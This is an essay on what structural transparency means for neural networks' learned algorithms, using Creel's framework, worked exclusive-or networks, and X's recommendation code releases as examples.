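# What counts as structural transparency of a learned algorithm

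## Learned algorithms and the code that carries them out

Structural transparency is knowledge of how a program's code carries out an algorithm. The term comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). In ordinary software, someone chooses a method, say for sorting a list, and writes code for it. Anyone who understands how that code does the sorting has structural transparency. The idea is harder to apply to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, because people write the procedure that trains a network, but the training produces a second procedure, the learned algorithm, that nobody wrote.

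Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to recover learned algorithms from the internals of neural networks. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Whether anything researchers have recovered counts as structural transparency depends partly on what "algorithm" and "code" mean for a network, which is not obvious for either word.

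### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron in a neural network is a small calculation that multiplies each of several numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the hidden layers pass activations forward, and the output layer gives the answer. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, though people often call both "the weights".

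Layers need the nonlinear step because without it, any stack of them is equivalent to a single weighted sum. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, illustrates the limits of such a sum with exclusive-or, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum that best fits this function outputs 0.5 for every input.

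Training sets the weights, which start as small random numbers. A training program runs the network on an example, scores the error, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times. The examples specify what the output should be but not what any neuron in the middle layers should compute, which is why, according to the textbook, those layers are called hidden.

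Researchers often use ablation to find out what a neuron contributes. They switch the neuron off, or replace its activation with another value, and see what happens to the output. Some neurons have a function that is easy to describe, such as detecting curves in an image. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic.

### Three things that go by the name of code

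"The network's code" can mean the program that trained the network, the program that runs it, or the weights. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) illustrates all three in a single file, 200 lines of Python that train and run a miniature language model on about 32,000 first names. One part of the file is the training loop. Another is a function that takes a character and its position and returns a score for each possible next character. The weights are a list of 4,192 numbers, which the program sets at random when it starts and then adjusts over a thousand training steps. At the start, the model predicts about as well as a random guess among its 27 symbols. By the end, it predicts better and produces invented names such as "kamon" and "karia". Only the 4,192 numbers change during training, while the lines that run the model stay the same, so whatever the model has learned about making names must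 be in those numbers.

Bigger projects keep the three further apart. In llama2.c, another of Karpathy's projects, a standard machine-learning library does the training and a separate C program of about 700 lines runs the trained model. According to SourceForge's *llama2 c.mirror* page, that program can also load models that Meta trained, with up to about 7 billion parameters. The same 700 lines behave differently when they load different weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes nanochat, a complete pipeline of roughly 8,000 lines that goes from raw text to a working chat assistant. Someone who understood all of that code would know how to make a chatbot, but not yet how the finished chatbot does any particular thing.

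Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, also count the training procedure as transparent and the trained network as opaque. They point out that students in a first course often have to program the procedure's central algorithm themselves. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, considered training less transparent, because nobody could guarantee in advance that the methods used for deep networks would work on a new problem. These views are compatible, because we can know every step of a training method, as Duede and Davey have in mind, without having the guarantee Lipton wanted.

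In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares a network's weights to compiled software. A compiler turns source code that people can read into a binary, a long string of machine instructions. The weights correspond to the binary, the architecture (the fixed arrangement of layers and operations) to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the machine's memory while it runs. Like the microgpt example, the comparison places the learned algorithm in the weights. The comparison is imperfect because training goes straight from an objective to the weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle", as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* puts it. Someone studying a network therefore can't assume that a readable version once existed, as an engineer taking apart a commercial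 binary usually can.

### Functions, algorithms and programs

A function, in the mathematical sense, is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a method for computing the outputs from the inputs, and a program is a particular text that implements the method. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, illustrates the difference with sorting. Putting a list in order is one function. Mergesort, which sorts the two halves of a list and then merges them, and quicksort, which picks an item and separates the smaller items from the larger, are two algorithms for it. If each student in a class programs mergesort, the class will produce many programs that implement the same algorithm. Creel relies on the same point to argue that knowing an algorithm is not enough to know the parts of a program that implements it.

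Saying exactly when two programs share an algorithm is harder. Yanofsky defines an algorithm as the whole set of programs that are "essentially" the same, such as programs that differ only in the order of two unrelated steps. This definition falls between treating every difference in the text as a different algorithm and treating all programs that give the same output for every input as one algorithm. The latter is too coarse because it makes algorithms no different from functions. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) gives the example of an efficient method and an exhaustive search that both find the lowest-weight set of links connecting a network, but do so in very different ways.

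Yanofsky concedes that the choice of a middle position is partly subjective. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), an older paper with the same main title, describes cases in which people can reasonably disagree about whether two programs implement the same algorithm. Any claim to have found a network's algorithm therefore depends on some standard of sameness, usually an unstated one. Many cases are clear enough that the choice of standard does not matter, including that of two very small networks.

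### Two networks for exclusive-or

Network A is the textbook's own solution to exclusive-or. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

Network B has the same shape and different weights:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

| Input (x1, x2) | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
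| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Both networks compute exclusive-or on the four binary inputs, but in different ways. Network A counts the inputs that are on. Its first hidden neuron holds the count, its second holds any excess over one, and the output is the count minus twice the excess. Network B compares the two inputs. One hidden neuron holds the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, the other holds the amount by which x2 exceeds x1, and the output is their sum, which equals the size of the difference.

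In the last row, the networks give different outputs at (0.5, 0.5) because the count is 1 and the difference is 0. Neither network is making a mistake, since exclusive-or has no correct answer there. Someone who knew only the networks' outputs on every binary input could not have predicted that they would disagree here.

A and B compute different functions once fractional inputs are allowed, but they also differ internally on the four inputs where their outputs match. In A, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations, so no later layer could recover which of the two inputs was on. In B, they produce different activations. The networks also fail on different inputs when h2 is ablated. A goes wrong only on (1, 1), where it outputs 2, while B goes wrong only on (0, 1), where it outputs 0.

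An explanation of A along these lines has two parts, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the "what" and the "where". The "what" is the algorithm, which counts and then corrects for the excess. The "where" is the algorithm's location in the network, with the count in h1 and the excess in h2. A person could know what the algorithm is without knowing where it is in the network.

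The code can also change while the algorithm stays put. Take network A and double everything that goes into h2, so that its two incoming weights rise from 1 to 2 and its bias goes from −1 to −2. Then halve the weight that leads out of it, from −2 to −1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2)
y = h1 − h2

The second neuron's activation is now twice what it was and its output weight is half what it was, so the result is the same for every input, including fractions, because ReLU(c·z) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that this rescaling works for any neuron in a fully connected ReLU network and any positive factor. The bias has to be scaled along with the incoming weights, as it is in the definition of the operation in *Path-conditioned training* (2026). If the bias stayed at −1, the second neuron would give 1 on (0, 1)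 and the output would wrongly be 0.

The rescaling changes four of Network A's nine parameters, counting two biases that are zero. If "code" means the weights, this is new code, but the program that runs the network stays the same. The algorithm is new only by a very strict standard, since the network still counts and still subtracts twice the excess. The only difference is that it records the excess in half-units.

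The original and rescaled networks are equivalent as finished programs, but they change differently if training resumes. On the input (1, 1), a small change to the weight leading out of h2 moves the output twice as far in the rescaled network as in the original, and a small change to a weight leading in moves it half as far. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows in general that rescaling a neuron preserves the network's function but alters how fast the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights change relative to each other during training.

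### When the list runs to billions

All of network A's weights fit on one line, and a reader can check every row of the table by hand in a couple of minutes. Reading microgpt's 4,192 parameters aloud at one per second would take seventy minutes, and reading those of a model with 200 billion parameters would take more than 6,300 years. Printed in 14-point type, the larger model's parameters would take up about 46 square miles, enough to cover San Francisco, according to SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026).

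One of Lipton's tests for transparency is whether a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time, given the input and the parameters. Network A passes this test, but a large language model does not. The result depends little on whether the model is a neural network, and Lipton notes that a big enough linear model or decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Duede and Davey similarly concede that the weights of a trained model are open to inspection, but add that nobody can survey them.

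Sheer length is not the only trouble, because even nine numbers do not explain themselves. The textbook warns that training would usually not find whole-number solutions as clean as network A. Rescaling both of A's hidden neurons by less convenient factors gives something closer to what one might meet in practice:

y = 1.25·ReLU(0.8·x1 + 0.8·x2) − 1.25·ReLU(1.6·x1 + 1.6·x2 − 1.6)

This is still network A, and it still counts its inputs, but a reader has to do some work to see it.

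Olah is more hopeful about long lists. A network's weights are a finite description of everything it will do, whereas the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a large network by trying its inputs one by one. Engineers have eventually made sense of compiled operating systems, which are also very large. Olah notes that they can do this because they can divide a program's memory into variables and work out what each one stands for. A network's activations would have to divide into meaningful parts in a similar way, and polysemantic neurons suggest that individual neurons are often not those parts.

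The division was easy for network A because one neuron held a count and the other held an excess, and the nine numbers made sense once the neurons had those labels. A list of 200 billion weights is just as complete as a list of nine, but it is much less clear that such labels exist for the larger network, or that a person who had them all would understand how it works.

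## What structural transparency is and whether it is enough

For Creel, structural transparency requires knowing how a program's parts work together to produce what it does, so labels for all the parts of a network would not be enough. She separates this from functional transparency, which is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and run transparency, which is knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. For a program that sorts a customer list, functional transparency would include knowing that it uses mergesort, structural transparency would include knowing how its loops and functions do the splitting and merging, and run transparency would include knowing that last Tuesday it ran on a server with a faulty memory chip.

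Creel considers only opacity that affects skilled people with full access to a system. She sets aside cases where a company keeps its code secret or a reader lacks the training to follow it.

### Reading code and understanding it

Structural transparency requires understanding, in Creel's words, "how the code as written brings about the result of the program". Being able to read the code is not enough. Creel reaches this definition by arguing that earlier ones are too weak.

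The philosopher Paul Humphreys proposed in 2004 that a computer model is transparent when a person can break the process between input and output into steps, each acceptable alone and in combination with the others. He blamed opacity partly on speed and suggested that a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine every step. Creel replies that speed hardly matters. A modern computer does even the simplest sum too fast for anyone to follow, yet anyone can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Creel sees size as the real obstacle, because checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime.

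A person with unlimited time could follow each step of a program without understanding how the steps interact to carry out the algorithm, or how much each one contributed to the result. Being able to break a program into steps is therefore not enough to make it transparent. If it were, every program would be transparent, because one can always trace a program's execution, and most modern code is already divided into named functions with specific tasks.

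Lipton's reasonable-time test, which he calls simulatability, deals with the problem of the endless checker. Creel considers this an improvement, but she objects that tracing a calculation links only one input with one output. A program that is mostly impenetrable may still have an easy path through it, such as when a bad input immediately produces an error message, and it would be odd to call the whole program transparent because of that path.

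Knowing how a program works can let a person predict its output without tracing every path. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, and a machine that traced a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years. But a person who knows how the program carries a digit from one column to the next can predict the answer for every pair, and knows where to look if the sums start coming out wrong. Creel argues more generally that people need a model of how a system treats inputs to predict its behaviour, to find the source of surprises, and even to know that they have covered every path. She allows that for some programs nobody can predict the output without running them, so structural transparency does not guarantee a shortcut to every answer.

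Lipton also proposed a test for a model's parts, called decomposability. A model passes if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Creel thinks structural transparency already includes what is useful in this test. Lipton had doubts about explaining parts one at a time. In a simple linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. An explanation of the vaccination weight that ignored the other inputs would therefore be unreliable.

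Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who study climate models, proposed a different standard. A climate model combines many sub-models, such as those for ocean circulation, sea ice and clouds. They would call it transparent if someone could say how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures, even without knowing how the sub-models relate to one another. Creel's counterexample is Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections, in which a strong economy outweighs other factors and keeps the incumbent party in power. Political scientists could attribute the model's predictive success to one component, but they remained dissatisfied because it did not explain how the economy has this effect. The comparison is a little loose, since they lacked knowledge about voters, not about a program. Still, ablation leaves a similar gap. Switching off the second hidden neuron in the counting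 network for exclusive-or shows which input it is needed for, but not that it holds the amount by which the count exceeds one.

Creel uses an example from cosmology to show what structural opacity can hide. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS, written in C, and CAMB, written in Fortran. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, and they had to check details such as the accuracy of numerical integration before the results agreed closely enough. Such errors can survive for a long time because a ready-made integration function may accept the data and return a number without performing the calculation the programmer expects, and tracing one's own code does not easily reveal the problem. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, treat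 dependence on other people's expertise as a source of opacity in itself, and give external libraries as an example.

The cosmology case supports Creel only in part. The scientists detected the trouble by comparing outputs, which requires no knowledge of how either package works. They needed to understand the implementation afterwards, to find and remove the causes.

### Whether structural knowledge yields the algorithm

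Creel holds that the three forms of transparency are dissociable, meaning that a person can have any one of them without the others. She therefore denies that structural transparency always brings functional transparency with it. One reason to disagree is that someone who knows how a program realises an algorithm would seem to know which algorithm it realises, just as someone who knows how a letter got to Lisbon knows that it got there.

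Nobody disputes that functional transparency can occur without structural transparency, since many different programs can carry out the same algorithm. The dispute is over whether structural transparency can occur without functional transparency. Creel claims that it can, but her argument is weaker than her claim. Humphreys expected that breaking a process into steps would reveal an explicit algorithm. Creel answers that a line-by-line or function-by-function breakdown is easy to obtain for any program and will not always reveal the algorithm. However, she has already argued that such a breakdown falls short of structural transparency, and she calls Humphreys' version of it partial. Her argument therefore shows that someone can have partial structural knowledge without knowing the algorithm, but not that someone could have complete structural knowledge without knowing it.

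Her discussion of neural networks makes the boundary less clear. She writes that we do not know how a network's learned algorithm "brings about the classification result". By her definitions, that sounds like a lack of structural transparency, but she concludes that we lack functional transparency.

Duede and Davey assume that structural transparency depends on knowing the algorithm. Their version of Creel's definition requires that a person can survey the program's code and see how it produces its results by following the algorithm. They argue that trained networks are algorithmically opaque and therefore structurally opaque too. They contrast these networks with the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in the 1970s to prove the Four Colour Theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. The program checked 1,834 graphs, and its authors could in principle say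 at any moment which graph it was checking and how. If a neural network were trained for the same job, an observer might be able to tell which graph it was working on, but generally not how it was evaluating that graph.

The inference is valid given their definition, because nobody can check code against an algorithm they do not know. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, starts from a different part of Creel's account, in which structural transparency is knowledge of a program's subcomponents and their relations, and this knowledge comes in degrees. Rabiza argues that identifying meaningful parts of a network, larger than single neurons, substantially reduces its structural opacity. However, breaking a model into its constituent functions does not guarantee full knowledge of the high-level rules that govern the whole system.

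Greif gives one reason to expect such a gap in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, comparing the computational elements of a model to the letters of an alphabet. The same elements can make up many different operations, and different sets of elements can make up the same operation, so the properties of the elements do not determine what the whole does. Greif is mainly interested in what a model represents in the world. The comparison applies less well to structural transparency, which covers relations as well as parts, because someone who has all the letters of a sentence in order has the sentence. But Greif adds that even someone who knows how the elements interact may not understand the whole if the interactions are too complex.

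Climate models offer a harder test, because programmers have patched many of them with kludges. A kludge is a local fix that makes the software work but has no basis in the model's underlying theory, as a more accurate representation of raindrop formation would. Creel says kludges reduce functional transparency. A climate model may appear to follow a tidy algorithm when the patches have changed that algorithm.

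Suppose an engineer understands what every patch in such a model does and what goes wrong without it. Whether the engineer knows the model's algorithm depends on how much detail belongs to an algorithm. The engineer does know it if an algorithm can be as long and untidy as the program that carries it out, but perhaps not if it has to be a compact set of rules, which may not exist for such a model. Yanofsky found the same choice about detail partly subjective when deciding whether two programs share an algorithm.

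The most defensible position seems to be that complete structural knowledge always yields an algorithm as detailed as the parts it describes, but not always a shorter one. If so, the forms of transparency can occur separately only if the algorithm has to be short. Duede and Davey also disagree with Rabiza less than it first appears, since they set a condition for a whole program while Rabiza describes progress towards meeting it. A researcher who understands a dozen parts of a network has made the kind of progress Rabiza means, but the network is still opaque by Duede and Davey's standard.

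### Explaining a particular run

Complete knowledge of an algorithm and its code may not explain why a program gave a particular result in a particular run. Scientists send telescopes up on balloons to measure cosmic microwave background radiation, and at that height cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. The output could then be wrong even if the code were perfect and fully understood. Creel uses this case to show why run transparency has to include the hardware. The experimenters use special circuits that are less susceptible to flipped bits and can detect and repair those that occur.

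Data can cause similar problems. Some courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some of these scores rely on the number of prior arrests. If people of different races face different chances of arrest for the same crime, the scores will carry that bias into sentencing. Creel says nobody can identify the problem from the algorithm or the code. This is slightly too strong, because a reader who saw prior arrests among the inputs might well suspect it. But that reader could not learn from the code how the police had made the arrests or how large the bias was.

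Structural knowledge probably leaves out little about a run when nothing has gone wrong. Appel and Haken's program ran for over a month and produced a proof that no human could survey, but Duede and Davey argue that when both the algorithm and the code are transparent, people may trust a run by default unless they have reason to think the computer malfunctioned. If the program has no random steps, someone who understands the code and has the input can also usually explain the output by running it again. Structural knowledge falls short when the machine has a fault or the data contain surprises. Rabiza lists both, along with the effects of compiling code into machine instructions, among the things that a mechanistic account of a network typically misses.

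Creel's example of run transparency in a neural network is DeepDream, a Google visualisation tool for networks that recognise images. To find out which features one of these networks used to recognise dumbbells, researchers started with random noise and repeatedly tested which of two random changes brought the image closer to what the network classified as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also the forearms and biceps of people lifting them. The researchers suspected that none of the training images showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

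Creel counts this as run transparency because it revealed a fact about the data, that the training pictures were full of biceps. The run must then be the training run, not one in which the network classified a particular photograph. The label still seems strained, because the generated pictures also showed what the trained network would respond to on any later run, which is knowledge about the learned algorithm. They did not show which neurons to change. Creel notes that researchers usually deal with such problems by retraining, perhaps with more pictures of dumbbells on their own.

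### Enough for what?

The DeepDream researchers found a fault without structural transparency, and some people would have little use for such transparency anyway. Creel discusses doctors who decline to use diagnostic software because it gives no reasons. LIME, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, provides reasons for individual answers. It measures how a system's answers vary around one case, fits a simple linear model to them, and reports the few factors that matter most. A doctor might see that sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue were the main factors in a diagnosis of flu.

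The original system never builds this linear model. It may weigh thousands of small factors, and a step-by-step record of how it did so would be useless to the doctor. Creel concludes that LIME provides no structural transparency but does provide a type of functional transparency, limited to one decision. That is a generous use of the term if functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, because LIME only approximates the program's behaviour near one patient. She applies a much stricter standard to structural transparency.

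LIME can also give limited help to the people who maintain a system. If it showed that toe injuries were an important symptom in predicting short-sightedness, they would know that the system had learned something strange. But they would need to know the system's structure to find out where that association is in the system and what else depends on it.

The detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register 600 million particle collisions per second, and the software keeps about 100 of them. Some physicists objected to letting deep networks make the selection because they wanted to be able to check and understand the procedure. Explanations of individual decisions would help these physicists less than they help a doctor, because the physicists worry about events that nobody has thought to test and would want to know how the system treats inputs in general.

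Creel holds that removing opacity entirely requires all three forms of transparency, but that one form can be enough for a particular goal. Her dissertation, *Opening the Black Box* (2021), argues that each way of knowing a system serves a different explanatory purpose. Mann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the practical side, listing eight sources of opacity and suggesting different remedies for each. Companies that depend on programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, are losing the last people who can maintain them, so they need structural knowledge, by reverse engineering if necessary. For a member of the public facing an unfamiliar system, deferring to experts at a trustworthy institution may be more sensible.

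*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires a functional understanding of how a trained system works as a whole. "Functional" here refers to how the parts are organised to work together, which is closer to Creel's structural transparency than to her functional transparency. If this argument is right, a good account of some parts of a network will not be enough to establish that it is safe, because a dangerous fault could be in the rest.

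### What X published and what it left out

*Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022), an undergraduate philosophy thesis at Stanford, sets the lowest bar for structural transparency. Kearns suggests that structural transparency for an AI model might involve obtaining the source code and documentation for any external functions. One of the thesis's examples is telling a person which Python file contains the model's code and that they can read it.

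A competent reader may be able to work out the structure of well-organised, hand-written software from its code and documentation alone. Even then, the code and documentation are only the materials for structural transparency. They help much less with a trained network, as Kearns's main example illustrates. Kearns can describe in some detail the architecture of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, but still calls it a black box because even its designers can have minimal understanding of how it arrives at a prediction.

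The social network X has published code several times. On 31 March 2023, when it was still Twitter, it released code for the system that recommends posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that this code did not directly specify how to rank posts. Models had learned the ranking from records of user behavior, and Twitter released neither the models nor the data. In *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*, Robison (2023) reports that critics called the release "completely dishonest" because it lacked vital data.

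CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* confirms that the release lacked key parameters and model weights, but reports that a readme file gave the relative value of different reactions. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75.

In January 2026 X published a new system with much simpler code. Its readme, quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, said the company had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, now ranks everything, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). The code became easier to read partly because more of what determines the ranking had moved into the network's weights. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*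 (2026), researchers said the release did not offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works.

A fuller release followed in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes how the system works. It collects candidate posts and removes some of them, including any more than 48 hours old. A network called Phoenix then estimates the probability that a particular viewer will like each remaining post, reply to it, report it and so on. A formula multiplies each probability by a fixed coefficient and combines the results into a score. These are some of the coefficients:

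| Predicted action | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Some readers wrongly concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes. The next day, the developers added a correction explaining that the coefficients apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of real likes and reports. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If Phoenix gave a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like would add 0.05 to the score and the report would subtract about 0.023. These readers had the right numbers but misunderstood how the program used them, which is a small example of Creel's point about reading code.

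With the correction, a reader can understand the formula and the adjustments around it well enough for them to count as structurally transparent. For instance, the code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author, so the reader can work out how following the author would have changed the score.

The formula does not explain why Phoenix would give a post about cycling a 10% chance of a like from one viewer and 2% from another. That depends on the network's trained weights, which are different from the coefficients in the table, although people often call both "weights". Antipov lists code for training and running Phoenix, synthetic data, and smaller configurations for experiments, but not the trained weights of the version that X uses. An outsider could train a small Phoenix on the synthetic data and study it, but it would be a different network with its own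 learned algorithm, and it might not rank posts for the same reasons.

X also began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which provides a little run transparency. Users in the test can download a summary of the labels X applied to their account and posts over the past month that may have limited their visibility. A user could learn from this that a spam label had kept posts out of recommendations, but not why Phoenix gave a post a low score.

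The missing weights are a problem of disclosure, which Creel leaves out of her account. X could fix this by publishing the weights, but a reader with the complete system would still need to work out how they produce the predictions. Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability* that a system can remain opaque even when it is deterministic and fully specified.

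## The objection to maps of many small units

If X published Phoenix's trained weights, an engineer could turn them into a complete component map, listing every neuron, the neurons it connects to and the weight of each connection. Creel thinks such a map would not be enough to understand a deep network. She accepts code maps and architecture diagrams as ways of representing structural knowledge of a program, but makes an exception for programs whose units are "tiny, simple, and numerous", as the neurons of a deep network are.

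Creel starts with the perceptron, a simple network that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. Its output neuron gives 1 if the weighted sum of its binary inputs is high enough and 0 otherwise. One perceptron can do simple logic such as AND and OR, and a stack of them makes a larger network. Creel concedes that someone with a larger network's weights and a new image could work out how each of thousands of neurons responds, layer by layer, and so predict how the network will classify the image. She accepts that, at least for smaller networks, this person knows in one sense how the code carries out the algorithm.

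She gives four reasons for thinking that something is still missing. There are too many neurons for a person to follow. There may be no shorter way to describe what they do together than to give a full account of it. The map does not show how much each neuron contributed to a result. And someone with the whole map may still not know why the network classifies images correctly.

### Four charges that come apart

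A large number of units does not by itself make an algorithm hard to understand. An engineer can use 160 logic gates, each simpler than a neuron, to build a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. A list of all the gates and their wires would be tedious to read, but the circuit is 32 copies of one five-gate stage, which adds two digits and passes a carry to the next stage. Someone who knows this understands the circuit, and would understand a 64-bit version just as well, although it has twice as many gates.

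Creel could accept this example, because the short description covers stages rather than gates. A list of gates alone would be insufficient. Her objection then applies to maps drawn at the wrong level, and doesn't settle whether a network has a better one.

The adder is easy because its parts repeat, but some systems may have no such pattern. Humphreys, drawing on the vision scientist David Marr, described cases in which many processes solve a problem by acting at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". A counting argument shows that some functions have no description much shorter than a full table of their outputs. A function with ten binary inputs and one binary output has a table of 1,024 rows, so there are 2^1024 such functions. There are fewer than 2^1000 descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one function in 16 million can have a description at least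 25 bits shorter than its table.

The counting argument does not show that any particular trained network lacks a short description, because trained networks are not random functions and the data they learn from are full of regularities. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have argued, however, that trained networks may have no compact description. This is plausible for a network that has memorised many facts, since a complete description would have to include them. But the network's method could still be short to describe, just as everyone understands how a telephone directory works even though its contents have no compact description.

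The charge about contributions would hold even for very small networks if it demanded one fixed score per neuron. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and computes OR by outputting 1 when the total is at least 1. If both inputs are on, switching off either one changes nothing, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Raising the threshold to 2, with the same inputs and weights, makes the perceptron compute AND. Switching off either input then changes the output from 1 to 0, so each seems fully responsible for the output.

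A label on one input can't record that input's contribution, because the contribution depends on the threshold and the other input. A reader can work out the effect of any ablation from a map that shows the threshold and both inputs. A deep network's weights contain the same information, but a person would have to trace thousands of neurons to extract it.

The charge about success combines several questions. For network A, the counting network for exclusive-or, a correctly labelled map explains the success. An image classifier's success also depends on what the images have in common and on how training produced these weights rather than others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes these questions. It uses "prediction opacity" for not knowing which real-world patterns a trained network has encoded, and "learning opacity"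 for not understanding how its weights developed.

Creel also complains that an observer could not tell why different networks might classify differently. The differences probably arise partly from training, which, as Stein and Raidl point out, is sensitive to the initial weights and the training data. A map of the finished network cannot show how it was trained, just as a radio's wiring diagram cannot show why the manufacturer chose that design. It seems unfair to count this against the map, since structural transparency concerns how a program works, not how it came about.

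### A bad map or a missing algorithm

Creel starts from the inadequacy of a map and concludes that functional transparency is missing. The problem could be the map, or the map could be adequate but the algorithm unknown. The exclusive-or network can have either problem.

In the rescaled version of network A, with weights such as 0.8 and −1.25, the map shows the right units and lacks only a description of the algorithm. Once told that the network counts its inputs, the reader understands it without any change to the map.

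Now suppose the original network A has an extra layer of two neurons, p and q, between its hidden layer and its output:

p = ReLU(h1 + h2)
q = ReLU(h1 − h2)
y = 1.5·q − 0.5·p

The output is the same as before for every input. On (1, 1), for example, the count h1 is 2 and the excess h2 is 1, so p is 3, q is 1 and the output is 0. But someone who knew the algorithm and looked for the count would not find it in any single neuron of the new layer. The count is the average of p and q, and the excess is half their difference. This layer needs a map with different units, and knowing the algorithm helps the reader find them.

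A person could trace every neuron and still fail to understand the network, either because the algorithm is missing from the description or because neurons are the wrong units. Creel's observation that tracing leaves us without understanding does not show which is the reason. If the algorithm is missing, researchers need a hypothesis about what the neurons do together. If the units are wrong, they need to look for the network's parts somewhere other than in single neurons. Real networks may well have both problems, and a hypothesis about one will often depend on a guess about the other.

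Beisbart (2026) lists the lack of informative higher-level descriptions as one partial cause of the difficulties people have with machine-learning models. He suggests clarifying "opacity" either as an umbrella term for these difficulties or as the name of one specific problem that does much to explain them. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks 2025) also discusses what the term means. Creel's objection fits the umbrella use better, because solving one of the problems she raises can leave the others unsolved.

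### Whether size is to blame

*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) proposes a way to find out which properties make networks opaque. Søgaard starts with a model that most people consider transparent, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules) or a small Naive Bayes classifier (which combines a separate probability for each feature of the input). He then adds one property of deep networks and considers whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is sufficient for opacity. This is a thought experiment, so the results rest on Søgaard's judgement of what an expert could understand, not on tests with people.

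He applies it to two kinds of opacity. A network has inference-opacity if experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training-opacity if they cannot explain how the training data led to its parameters.

| Property of deep networks | What it means | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
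| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | The network passes on continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its decision boundaries are not straight | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order is guaranteed not to matter |

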